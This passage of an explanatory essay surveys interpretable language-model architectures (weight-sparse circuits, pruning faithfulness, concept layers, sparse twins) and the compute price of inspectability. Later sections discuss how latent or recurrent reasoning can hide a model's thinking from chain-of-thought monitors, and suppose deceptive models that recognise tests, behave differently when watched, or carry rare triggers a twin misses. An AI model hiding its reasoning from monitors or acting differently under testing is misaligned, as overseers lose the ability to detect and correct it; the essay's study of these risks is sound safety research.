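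The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit for a task made performance on that task collapse.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

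### How the model closes a string

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The smallest closes strings, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company describes it in four steps:

1. The token embeddings represent single quotes in one coordinate of the residual stream and double quotes in another.
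2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these coordinates. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it classifies them.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The last token's query is nearly constant, so it attends to the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
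4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token, where its sign determines which closing quote gets the higher score.

If the attention score is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens, softmax gives the quote 99.7% of the attention. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs almost exactly that value.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, most of which are not used in this task. Only some nodes kept the same meaning across the whole pretraining data. The researchers also tested whether the query could be treated as a constant. Fixing it everywhere raised the pretraining loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed the head's output, so the simplification is good but not exact.

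### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. In a 20-token text, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two gives 0.10. But a nested list in an 80-token text gives only 0.025, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake.

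Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar averaging method. Correct predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence than a small circuit with a low task loss, because the predicted mistakes occurred in the full model.

This circuit is less self-contained than the first. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out other channels and neurons that have another 1,217 edges. The researchers could only partly explain how the model tracks a variable's type. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

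### Smaller design choices

The models also differ from an ordinary GPT-2 in several details. Gao and colleagues measured the effects of some of these differences but justified others only by argument or impression.

| Choice | Intended benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | a coordinate of zero stays zero | theoretical argument, no reported comparison |
| Learned attention sink in some models | cleaner attention circuits | little effect on loss in a direct comparison; cleaner circuits are the researchers' observation |
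| Heads with 16 dimensions | heads with a single meaning | anecdotal |
| Dense bigram table | fewer sparse weights spent on common word pairs | lower loss in a direct comparison |
| One in four activations nonzero | smaller circuits at equal loss | measured; too much sparsity made the trade-off worse |

RMSNorm suits weight-sparse models better than LayerNorm because it keeps zeros at zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so it turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6), which gives nonzero values to coordinates that carried no signal. RMSNorm gives (2, 0, 0, 0). Its learned scaling can also be folded into the next matrix without making any zero weight nonzero, whereas folding in LayerNorm's mean subtraction would make the matrix dense.

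The learned sink is the extra softmax term that gpt-oss also uses. In the bracket circuit, it acts as the threshold because the second head attends to the sink unless the list is nested deeply enough for another token to outweigh it.

Small attention heads are the hardest choice to justify because they make the model slower to run and, in 7B experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, worsened perplexity. The bigram table, which adds a score for every possible next token based only on the current one, is easier to justify because a researcher can read each entry directly.

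The researchers also forced every neuron to keep at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons would become permanently inactive. They are unsure whether they would do this again, because it increased the loss and may keep meaningless neurons active.

### Why sparse models are expensive

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and use, mainly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for all other units. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't fit into dense blocks, so the hardware either multiplies by many zeros or uses the slower units.

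Training adds further inefficiencies. The gradients and the optimiser's running averages remain dense, because any zero weight might become nonzero at the next step. Many neurons also die during training. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but argue that even specialised hardware could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because it would need extra space for the wiring that routes each weight separately.

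Researchers could not scale weight-sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 Small has, without losing interpretability. Even in small models, circuits for harder tasks contain nodes with several functions. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate, so explaining them requires more than saying whether they are on or off.

In a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the cost "terrible". He sees the need for special pretraining as a drawback that the team accepted because the resulting circuits are very clean.

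### Whether pruning finds the model's real computation

A small circuit that does a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and mostly replicated OpenAI's main result. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

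Drori then found several signs that the circuits were misleading. The clearest came from a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a pattern no normal text would have taught it. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. This was larger than the circuit of about 10 nodes for an ordinary pronoun task, but ideally pruning would not have produced a circuit for the nonsense task at all.

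Other circuits worked differently from the full model. In one, a head that attended to a person's name in the full model spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that were active almost exclusively at names. Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning.

Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. This shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. On same-gender prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that almost always chose the wrong one.

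Normalisation contributes to the problem, as it does to self-repair, by scaling up what remains after pruning, so a few nodes that each add a little to the correct answer can determine the output. When Drori froze the normalisation divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Freezing isn't a complete solution, because it made circuits generalise better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

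Drori replaced removed activations with zeros. Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits, but they acknowledge that their circuits would fail the strictest tests of faithfulness. The 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on the pruning method, so it is less certain than the bracket circuit, whose predictions held in the full model. Drori's results count against the pruning rather than sparse training. One commenter on the post suggests testing circuits by removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that errors can't cancel out.

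### Explaining single weights

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying what each weight does on ordinary text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short piece of code that checks the tokens in the text.

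To score a rule $f$, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies. If these losses are 2.340, 2.344 and 2.341, the rule recovers 75% of the weight's effect. A weight counts as explained if the rule recovers at least 75%, the opposite rule recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. One weight in OpenAI's model easily met these criteria with the rule that the token is "import" or "from".

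The table shows the share of weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

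Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Few weights in the dense models have a large effect on the loss, which makes those models' scores noisier, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ranking among weights with effects of similar size. The percentages are rough, since they varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules.

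These results support the claim that sparsity makes individual weights more meaningful, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The researchers point out that most of a sparse model's weights are explained if the zeros are counted too, but that would be true of any model in which 99% of the weights are zero.

The rules also show when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Most check for a particular token, and none track longer structures such as an open string. Some weights may therefore have a clear function that the rules can't express. But even simple rules can add detail. A neuron that seemed to detect numbers had nine input weights, each with its own rule, and several rules distinguished one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

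### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Since sparse models are too expensive to replace dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain a dense model that already exists. They train a sparse model with the same number of layers and connect the two with bridges before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which translates the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which translates back:

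$$h_i^s \approx f_i(h_i^d), \qquad h_i^d \approx g_i(h_i^s)$$

The training loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of mixed runs, in which either model processes the first few layers, a bridge translates the activations, and the other model finishes. This encourages the two models to compute similar things at the same depth.

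A researcher can then change one understandable node in the sparse model and use the decoder to make the corresponding change in the dense one. In a four-layer dense model, changing the sparse node for quote type from double to single made a single closing quote much more likely. A similar edit for whether a line of code should end in a colon worked less well.

The edits show that the sparse node corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes that direction by the same steps. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, to save computing power.

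Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each weight matrix of a dense model as the product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each intermediate unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from one limited set of coordinates and writes to another, so researchers can remove it as they would a neuron. The method needs only a small amount of text to identify the inputs that the approximation has to handle well.

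When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with factorised versions, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning only the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44. A model they pretrained using OpenAI's method, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The factorised model used 21 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's own pretraining, while the pretrained one used 2.9 billion.

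On two tasks, the two models' circuits were of broadly similar size. On the other two, removing the circuit hurt performance in the factorised model, but in the pretrained sparse model it hardly hurt performance or even improved it. Only about 68% of the weights in each model were zero, far fewer than in OpenAI's sparsest models, so this comparison doesn't show that factorising is as good as OpenAI's approach in general. But Yan and colleagues also factorised a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model than anyone has trained with extreme weight sparsity. As with Draye and colleagues' sparse attention, the circuits describe a modified model and need checking in the original.

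### Limiting how many neurons are active

Another approach leaves the weights dense but allows only a few neurons to be active at each token. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this with an MLP that applies ReLU and then keeps only the $K$ largest activations, as a TopK SAE does. This sets an exact limit on the number of active neurons, whereas SoLU only discourages having many.

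Their main model has five layers, was trained on short children's stories and uses 8 of its 8,192 neurons per layer at each token. In an automated interpretability test like the one for SAE features, descriptions of its neurons were 87% accurate on average at predicting where the neurons would be active, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for one with the same number of neurons. Most of the improvement therefore comes from sparsity rather than from having more neurons.

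Matching the dense model's loss took eight times as many neurons. Across 35 models, loss followed the approximate formula

$$L \approx 1.70\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the loss constant. This is a far lower price than weight sparsity demands, but nobody has shown that the formula holds for large models.

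Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits for 15 prompts. Fourteen of the circuits had at most 50 neurons and reproduced at least 95% of the model's original probability for the next token. The researchers zeroed all the other neurons, so Drori's criticism may apply here too. In another example, the model predicted "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy. Removing the 11-neuron circuit left "eat" with 20% of its original probability.

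The model may be most useful for testing other tools, because its MLP output is designed to be a sum of eight known directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the right size and sparsity recovered these directions poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47. A transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.71. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the units that produced them.

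### Mixture-of-experts models with readable experts

A mixture-of-experts layer is also wide and sparse. With 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each and two experts active per token, it behaves like an MLP with 64,000 neurons, at most 2,000 of which are active. Many models already use such layers to save computing power, so this design avoids the hardware problem of scattered weights.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, adapted the layer for inspection. Their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside the experts, so that many neurons are exactly zero, and sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Calculating every expert's activations would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number from simple statistics of the weights:

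$$\text{active neurons in expert } j \approx D\,\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the number of neurons per expert, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs for that token, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Training also makes the chosen experts sparser, because the routing scores depend on the experts' own weights.

The design grew out of experiments with chess, where researchers can check neurons against facts about the board. They scored how well single neurons matched these facts. Widening the MLP in small dense models raised the score to 0.53, while an SAE on a narrower model with a similar total number of parameters scored 0.45. Sparser activations usually helped, but the sparsest models were not always the best. On language, Yang and colleagues report better perplexity than GPT-2 and more interpretable features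 than SAEs provide. Because the comparison is with GPT-2, the evidence concerns models of modest ability.

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already offer part of this benefit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined a wide range of them and found experts more interpretable than dense MLPs, especially in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. The experts seemed to specialise in particular linguistic or semantic operations instead of broad subjects. Korznikov and colleagues, however, regard the active units in such models as polysemantic. Both views can be right if an expert as a whole has a recognisable function but its individual neurons are polysemantic. Experiments by inneratom-ai showed that neurons can also look selective merely because the router sends them only certain tokens.

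### Language models built around labelled concepts

The company Guide Labs has taken the least restrictive approach. In Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), it announced an eight-billion-weight model that it calls the first inherently interpretable language model. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. Most of it is a fairly ordinary transformer, but a concept layer rewrites the final vector before the model calculates its output scores. According to Guide Labs, the new vector has three parts, so the score of token $t$ is

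$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot \left(\sum_k c_k\,e_k + r + \epsilon\right)$$

where $u_t$ is the output vector for the token, $c_k$ the strength of labelled concept $k$, and $e_k$ the concept's direction. The vector $r$ contains features without labels, and $\epsilon$ is a small correction. If a concept has a strength of 2 and $u_t \cdot e_k$ is 1.5, it adds exactly 3 to the token's score. A user can strengthen or suppress the concept by changing $c_k$.

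Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, explains where the labels come from. The company extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens with them. The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling's weights. The company says the layer causes only a small loss in performance, which stays fixed as models grow, and that Steerling scores within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

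The company also claims that its interpretability measures improve with scale. Some improvement is expected, because the model is trained directly to predict the concept labels, and larger models usually do better at what they are trained to do.

A more basic limitation is that the exact sum covers only the last step, so it can show that a concept raised a token's score but not how the preceding transformer computed that the concept was present. The labels could also be wrong or incomplete. One objection, raised in a forum post about *Steerling-8B*, is that training a model to match labelled concepts may make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. The formula partly addresses this objection, because each concept's direction does affect the score. But it can't guarantee that a direction labelled "medicine" represents only medicine, or that the unlabelled part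 contains nothing important.

Steerling is much larger than OpenAI's weight-sparse models and needs far less compute for its level of ability, but its explanations cover less of the computation. The quote-closing circuit in OpenAI's models traces an answer from the input tokens to the output, whereas Steerling's concept layer doesn't explain the computation before the final vector.

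## Deciding how much capability to give up for inspectability

Designs that make a model easier to inspect vary widely in how much performance or compute they sacrifice. Adding a gate to each attention head slows a model by less than 2% and doesn't make its predictions worse. Removing normalisation or making attention sparse usually raises the prediction loss by between 0.5% and 3%. Training with nearly all weights at zero takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to reach the same capability. A lab can compare the slowdown, the higher loss and the extra compute only if it expresses them in the same unit.

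### What a loss gap costs in compute

Loss falls slowly as training compute grows. A common approximation is

$$L = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the compute and a lab estimates the constants $a$ and $\alpha$ from its earlier training runs. If a design change raises the loss from $L$ to $L'$, returning to $L$ takes more compute by a factor of

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L'}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

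GPT-2 XL's loss rose from 2.374 to 2.399, or about 1.1%, after Baroni and colleagues removed its LayerNorm. If we assume that loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, recovering the original loss would take $(2.399/2.374)^{20}$ times as much compute. This is about 23% more, so a 100-day training run would take 123 days on the same hardware.

The answer depends heavily on the exponent:

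| Exponent $\alpha$ | Extra compute for the same gap |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 23% |
| 0.07 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.15 | 7% |

The exponent also has to match the formula. Text is never fully predictable, so many researchers subtract an unavoidable part of the loss before fitting the curve. If 1.7 of the 2.374 is unavoidable, the gap is 3.7% of the remaining 0.674. An exponent of 0.15 on this remainder gives 27% more compute, close to the original estimate. Applying the old exponent of 0.05 to the remainder would wrongly give 107%.

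The next table applies the simple formula with an exponent of 0.05. For the SoLU activation function, it assumes that compute is proportional to the number of weights.

| Design | Reported price | Compute for equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| One gate per attention head | no rise in perplexity, under 2% slower | up to 1.02 times |
| Sparse attention in GPT-2 | loss rises from 3.48 to 3.50 | 1.12 times |
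| No LayerNorm in GPT-2 XL | loss rises from 2.374 to 2.399 | 1.23 times |
| Sparse attention in OLMo-7B | loss rises from 2.25 to 2.29 | 1.42 times |
| SoLU without the extra LayerNorm | performs like a model 30% to 50% smaller | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | 100 to 1,000 times |

These figures are rough. For the converted models, they leave out the resources used to convert them. They can also include losses that the design didn't cause. For example, fine-tuning GPT-2 XL with LayerNorm in place raised its loss to 2.382. Measured against that control, the penalty for removing LayerNorm is 15% instead of 23%.

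Extra training compute can also make a model more expensive to use. If a lab splits the additional 23% equally between a larger model and more training text, the model grows by about 11%, and so does the cost of each token it produces.

Two designs with the same pretraining loss may not be equally capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. The two designs might respond differently to that stage, so a lab should compare them again afterwards.

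A lab can also express a loss gap as a delay. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. On that sample, a gap of 0.022 would have set the company back a year at the earlier pace but about seven weeks at the later one. The GPT-2 gap can't be converted this way, because losses on different texts are not comparable.

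### Arguments for paying

A lab may give up very little capability if it chooses its architecture well. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that many architectures might perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to reverse engineer. Because researchers at an AI company can influence the architecture they will later have to study, Elhage and colleagues proposed looking for the most tractable architectures and encouraging other developers to use them. The 7B experiments with normalisation and gates support the claim about similar performance, but researchers have largely not tested whether any of those designs is easier to understand.

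Cynthia Rudin had made a similar argument about machine learning in general. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that people often overstate the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She reasoned that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is probably simple enough to understand. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin also warned that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to a complicated model, since a completely faithful one would be the model itself.

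Her evidence applies only partly to language models. It is strongest for tabular data whose columns, such as age, have a clear meaning before training starts. A language model has to learn its own internal concepts, and the capability lost by making weights sparse suggests that some kinds of interpretability require giving up a lot of capability in such models.

Some safety arguments also need an exact account of a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use. It might include the claim that a model has no mechanism for recognising when somebody is testing it. Explaining 90% of the model cannot establish this, because the mechanism could be in the other 10%. Behavioural tests can't establish it either if the model behaves differently during tests. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that standard behavioural safety measures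 are not robust to deceptive models.

Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that developers should not make AI systems more capable if that makes them harder to scrutinise, because accountability suffers when nobody can monitor what a system does.

### Arguments against paying, and the replies

The most practical objection is competition. If one lab accepts a 23% added cost and its rivals don't, it has to pay more for the same model or sell a weaker one. Customers may then switch to a rival's model, which lacks the protection of the inspectable design. A shared rule would put the same added cost on every lab, but labs keep their architectures secret, so the rule would need some way to check compliance. For changes that add 2% or less to the cost, the competitive disadvantage is too small to be decisive.

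Giving up capability could also make people less safe. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist says the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems. But he expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence people have in monitoring. If he is right, a lab may be able to deploy an inspectable model sooner than a slightly stronger one that it can't monitor.

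Another objection is that measures of interpretability may reward models that only look easier to understand. SoLU, for example, made strong activations easier to read but seems to have hidden other concepts in weak ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that small circuits for particular tasks do not fully capture what people mean by interpretability. The problem gets worse when a lab uses such a score to choose its architecture, because it may select the design that benefits most from what the score fails to measure. The lab could then trust its model more without understanding it any better.

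Someone who favours giving up capability for inspectability can answer this objection with a better test. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes auditing games, in which researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way and auditors try to work out what is wrong with it. The researchers know the right answer, so they can reject an explanation that is plausible but wrong. Redwood Research wants auditors to identify the behaviour, its motive, the situations that trigger it and the training that caused it. The main difficulty is realism, since a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged by itself.

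Opponents can also argue that researchers will adapt their tools to ordinary models. Researchers can bypass PC1 when they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and they can hold normalisation divisors fixed when they attribute an output. Each correction has to be developed only once, whereas a more inspectable architecture would add to the cost of every training run. Proponents can reply that corrections need checking on each new model and do not solve everything. For example, bypassing PC1 left roughly half of all SAE features unstable. This reply is weaker because no one has shown that a different architecture makes those features stable.

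Neurons in ordinary models may already be readable, in which case a lab would be giving up capability for something it already has. But explaining one token in the larger models that inneratom-ai tested still takes more than 100,000 neurons, so a design that needs far fewer could be valuable even if every neuron in today's models has a clear meaning.

The changes with the least overhead are reasonable on present evidence, since gates also make training more stable and a lab may want them anyway. An overhead of 20% or more is harder to defend until someone shows that auditors find more problems in the resulting model.

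### A dense production model with an inspectable twin

A lab could avoid most of the loss in capability by deploying an ordinary dense model and training a second, more inspectable model to explain it. Gao and colleagues developed an early version of this approach by connecting sparse models to dense ones with bridges.

A weight-sparse twin with a realistic compute budget would be far weaker than the production model. Suppose a lab trains a twin with 1% of the production model's compute, and the twin uses that compute 100 times less efficiently. It will be about as capable as a dense model trained with a ten-thousandth of the production model's compute. If loss is proportional to compute^−0.05, the twin's loss would be about 58% higher than the production model's, so it probably couldn't do many of the tasks that make the production model worth inspecting.

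For this reason, Gao and colleagues think it is infeasible to explain a whole frontier model with their method. They propose building a series of sparse models, up to the capability of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model), and looking in them for circuit patterns that might recur in frontier models. They also think that bridged twins trained only on narrow subjects such as deception could provide useful evidence for safety cases.

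Both proposals assume that sparse and dense models work in similar ways. As preliminary evidence, Gao and colleagues found that both kinds of model had difficulty predicting largely the same tokens. This is weak support, because two models can make the same predictions by different methods. For example, one program might add numbers by looking up the answers in a table, and another by carrying digits. They agree on every sum in the table, but an explanation of the second would give the wrong idea of what the first does with larger numbers.

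A twin can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose the production model misbehaves only after a trigger that occurs once in ten million tokens, and the twin's error on those tokens is larger by 10. The twin's average error rises by only 0.000001, which is far too small to notice. Training therefore does almost nothing to make the twin copy the behaviour, and the two models can match well on average whether or not it does. If the lab trains the twin only on narrow data, the trigger may never appear in that data.

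The twin also becomes outdated whenever the production model changes. Reinforcement learning after pretraining may alter the behaviour the lab wants to understand, so the lab would have to update the twin after each round and check again that it matches the production model.

A twin is more useful for suggesting problems in the production model than for ruling them out. If researchers find a circuit for deceiving users in the twin, they can look for it in the production model and test it there by patching. But the production model may have such a circuit even if the twin doesn't. Converted copies, such as a version with sparse attention or without normalisation, avoid part of this problem because they start from the production model's weights and keep most of its ability, though they simplify the computation less than a twin does.

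### Reasoning in hidden vectors instead of text

The most urgent choice between efficiency and inspection concerns how models reason. A transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. For longer problems, it writes intermediate results in a chain of thought and reads them back later. People or other models can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs.

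This kind of monitoring depends on the architecture. Attention also passes hidden information between positions, but only from lower layers to higher ones, so a chain of hidden steps in a standard transformer must end at the last layer. To continue the computation, the model has to output a token. Other designs remove or loosen this limit. In latent reasoning, the model feeds a vector back into itself instead of a token. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes the residual stream through the same layers several times before producing a token.

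A token from Llama 2 7B's vocabulary of 32,000 conveys at most 15 bits, while a residual stream vector in the same model takes up 65,536 bits (4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each). Passing on the vector instead of the token would therefore let the model convey far more information, but in a form that nobody can simply read.

Looping a few times has a more limited effect, but even doubling a model's depth can completely hide its reasoning on some problems. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 sequential steps. A model that can perform 50 steps per token has to write at least 20 tokens, and one that can perform 100 has to write at least 10, so both leave some text to monitor. But on a problem that takes 80 steps, only the shallower model has to write anything down.

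In July 2025, about 40 researchers from competing labs and from outside the industry, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, published a joint paper about this risk. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. It acknowledges that monitoring misses some misbehaviour, but recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

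Fourteen months later, Pachocki and Greenblatt disagreed about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the start of September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a method that appeals commercially because it can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt (Fortune, 2026). Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that he did not deny that the model used recurrence. His reply suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, but it doesn't settle what happens on easier ones.

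Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's chains of thought were often shorter and sometimes nearly empty, and that they often left out evidence a monitor would need. OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not caused this, and linked the decline to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning.

A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), makes the role of architecture less clear. It found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without visible text. Wang and Low's team expects models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. These results are consistent with OpenAI's statement about Astra, because a particular change may have had little effect in a particular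 model. But outsiders can't check that without knowing the architecture.

If improving perplexity is a major cause of declining monitorability, keeping the standard architecture will only slow the decline. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, presents evidence that better perplexity consistently increases what models can do without visible reasoning, and adds that architectural changes can increase this further. Labs should therefore judge a new architecture by how much hidden reasoning it adds beyond what the same improvement in general ability would have brought.

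Tools that read activations could replace some of the lost text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) discusses probes, the logit lens and decoders that translate hidden vectors into words, but says it is unclear whether they recover what a monitor would have learned from written reasoning. The extreme activations that normalisation and attention can produce also interfere with these tools. If models reason more in hidden vectors, researchers will have less text to read, so choices about normalisation, gates and optimisers will matter more.

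### What labs have said about choosing an architecture

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives the clearest industry recommendation. Its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, all else equal, to "prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning" until interpretability methods provide similar insight. It suggests that a developer might reject a change that slightly improves capability but makes the reasoning much less readable. But it also says that other considerations may override its recommendations, and it gives no figure for how much capability a developer should be willing to give up.

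Pachocki writes that OpenAI tries not to supervise chains of thought during training, because a model under such pressure could learn to hide bad intentions. The company also hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users partly to avoid that pressure. Pachocki now says that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring chains of thought, and hopes to combine it with monitors that read activations.

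Astra's system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, says the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". According to Gizmodo, the card does not explain how OpenAI would define the limit. Without a definition, nobody outside the company can tell whether a future model has crossed the limit.

These statements are about text, and neither Pachocki's essay nor the Forum's brief mentions normalisation layers, activation functions or optimisers. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI built models specifically for inspection in the SoLU and weight-sparse experiments, but those papers do not commit either company to using such designs in its products.

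Redwood Research proposes that labs publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability, and report how much of their research budget goes to architectures that could hide reasoning. It also wants labs to regularly report opaque serial depth, a measure from Google DeepMind that estimates how much sequential reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. The figures should cover internal prototypes, and third parties should verify them. Verification wouldn't necessarily expose the architecture, because the third party could interview employees and offer them a way to report false claims.

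*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each. One condition is that the model must produce written reasoning and need it to solve complex problems. An architecture with hidden reasoning can violate this condition, and a better monitor can't compensate because the reasoning it needs to read isn't written down.

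### Questions for a proposed change

A lab can ask the following questions about a design that makes a model easier to inspect or one that improves performance but makes inspection harder.

1. How much compute does the change cost or save at equal loss? The estimate should use an exponent from the lab's own training runs and cover several model sizes and random seeds. The lab should also compare the models after reinforcement learning.
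2. What will researchers be able to find out with the change, or no longer be able to find out? An exact split of the output scores helps to explain a single answer, but it may add nothing to a monitor that only has to flag suspicious conversations.
3. Does an ordinary model do just as well once researchers have applied the known corrections? If so, the change saves preparation time and little else.
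4. Do auditors find more planted behaviours, or find them faster, when they don't know what to look for?
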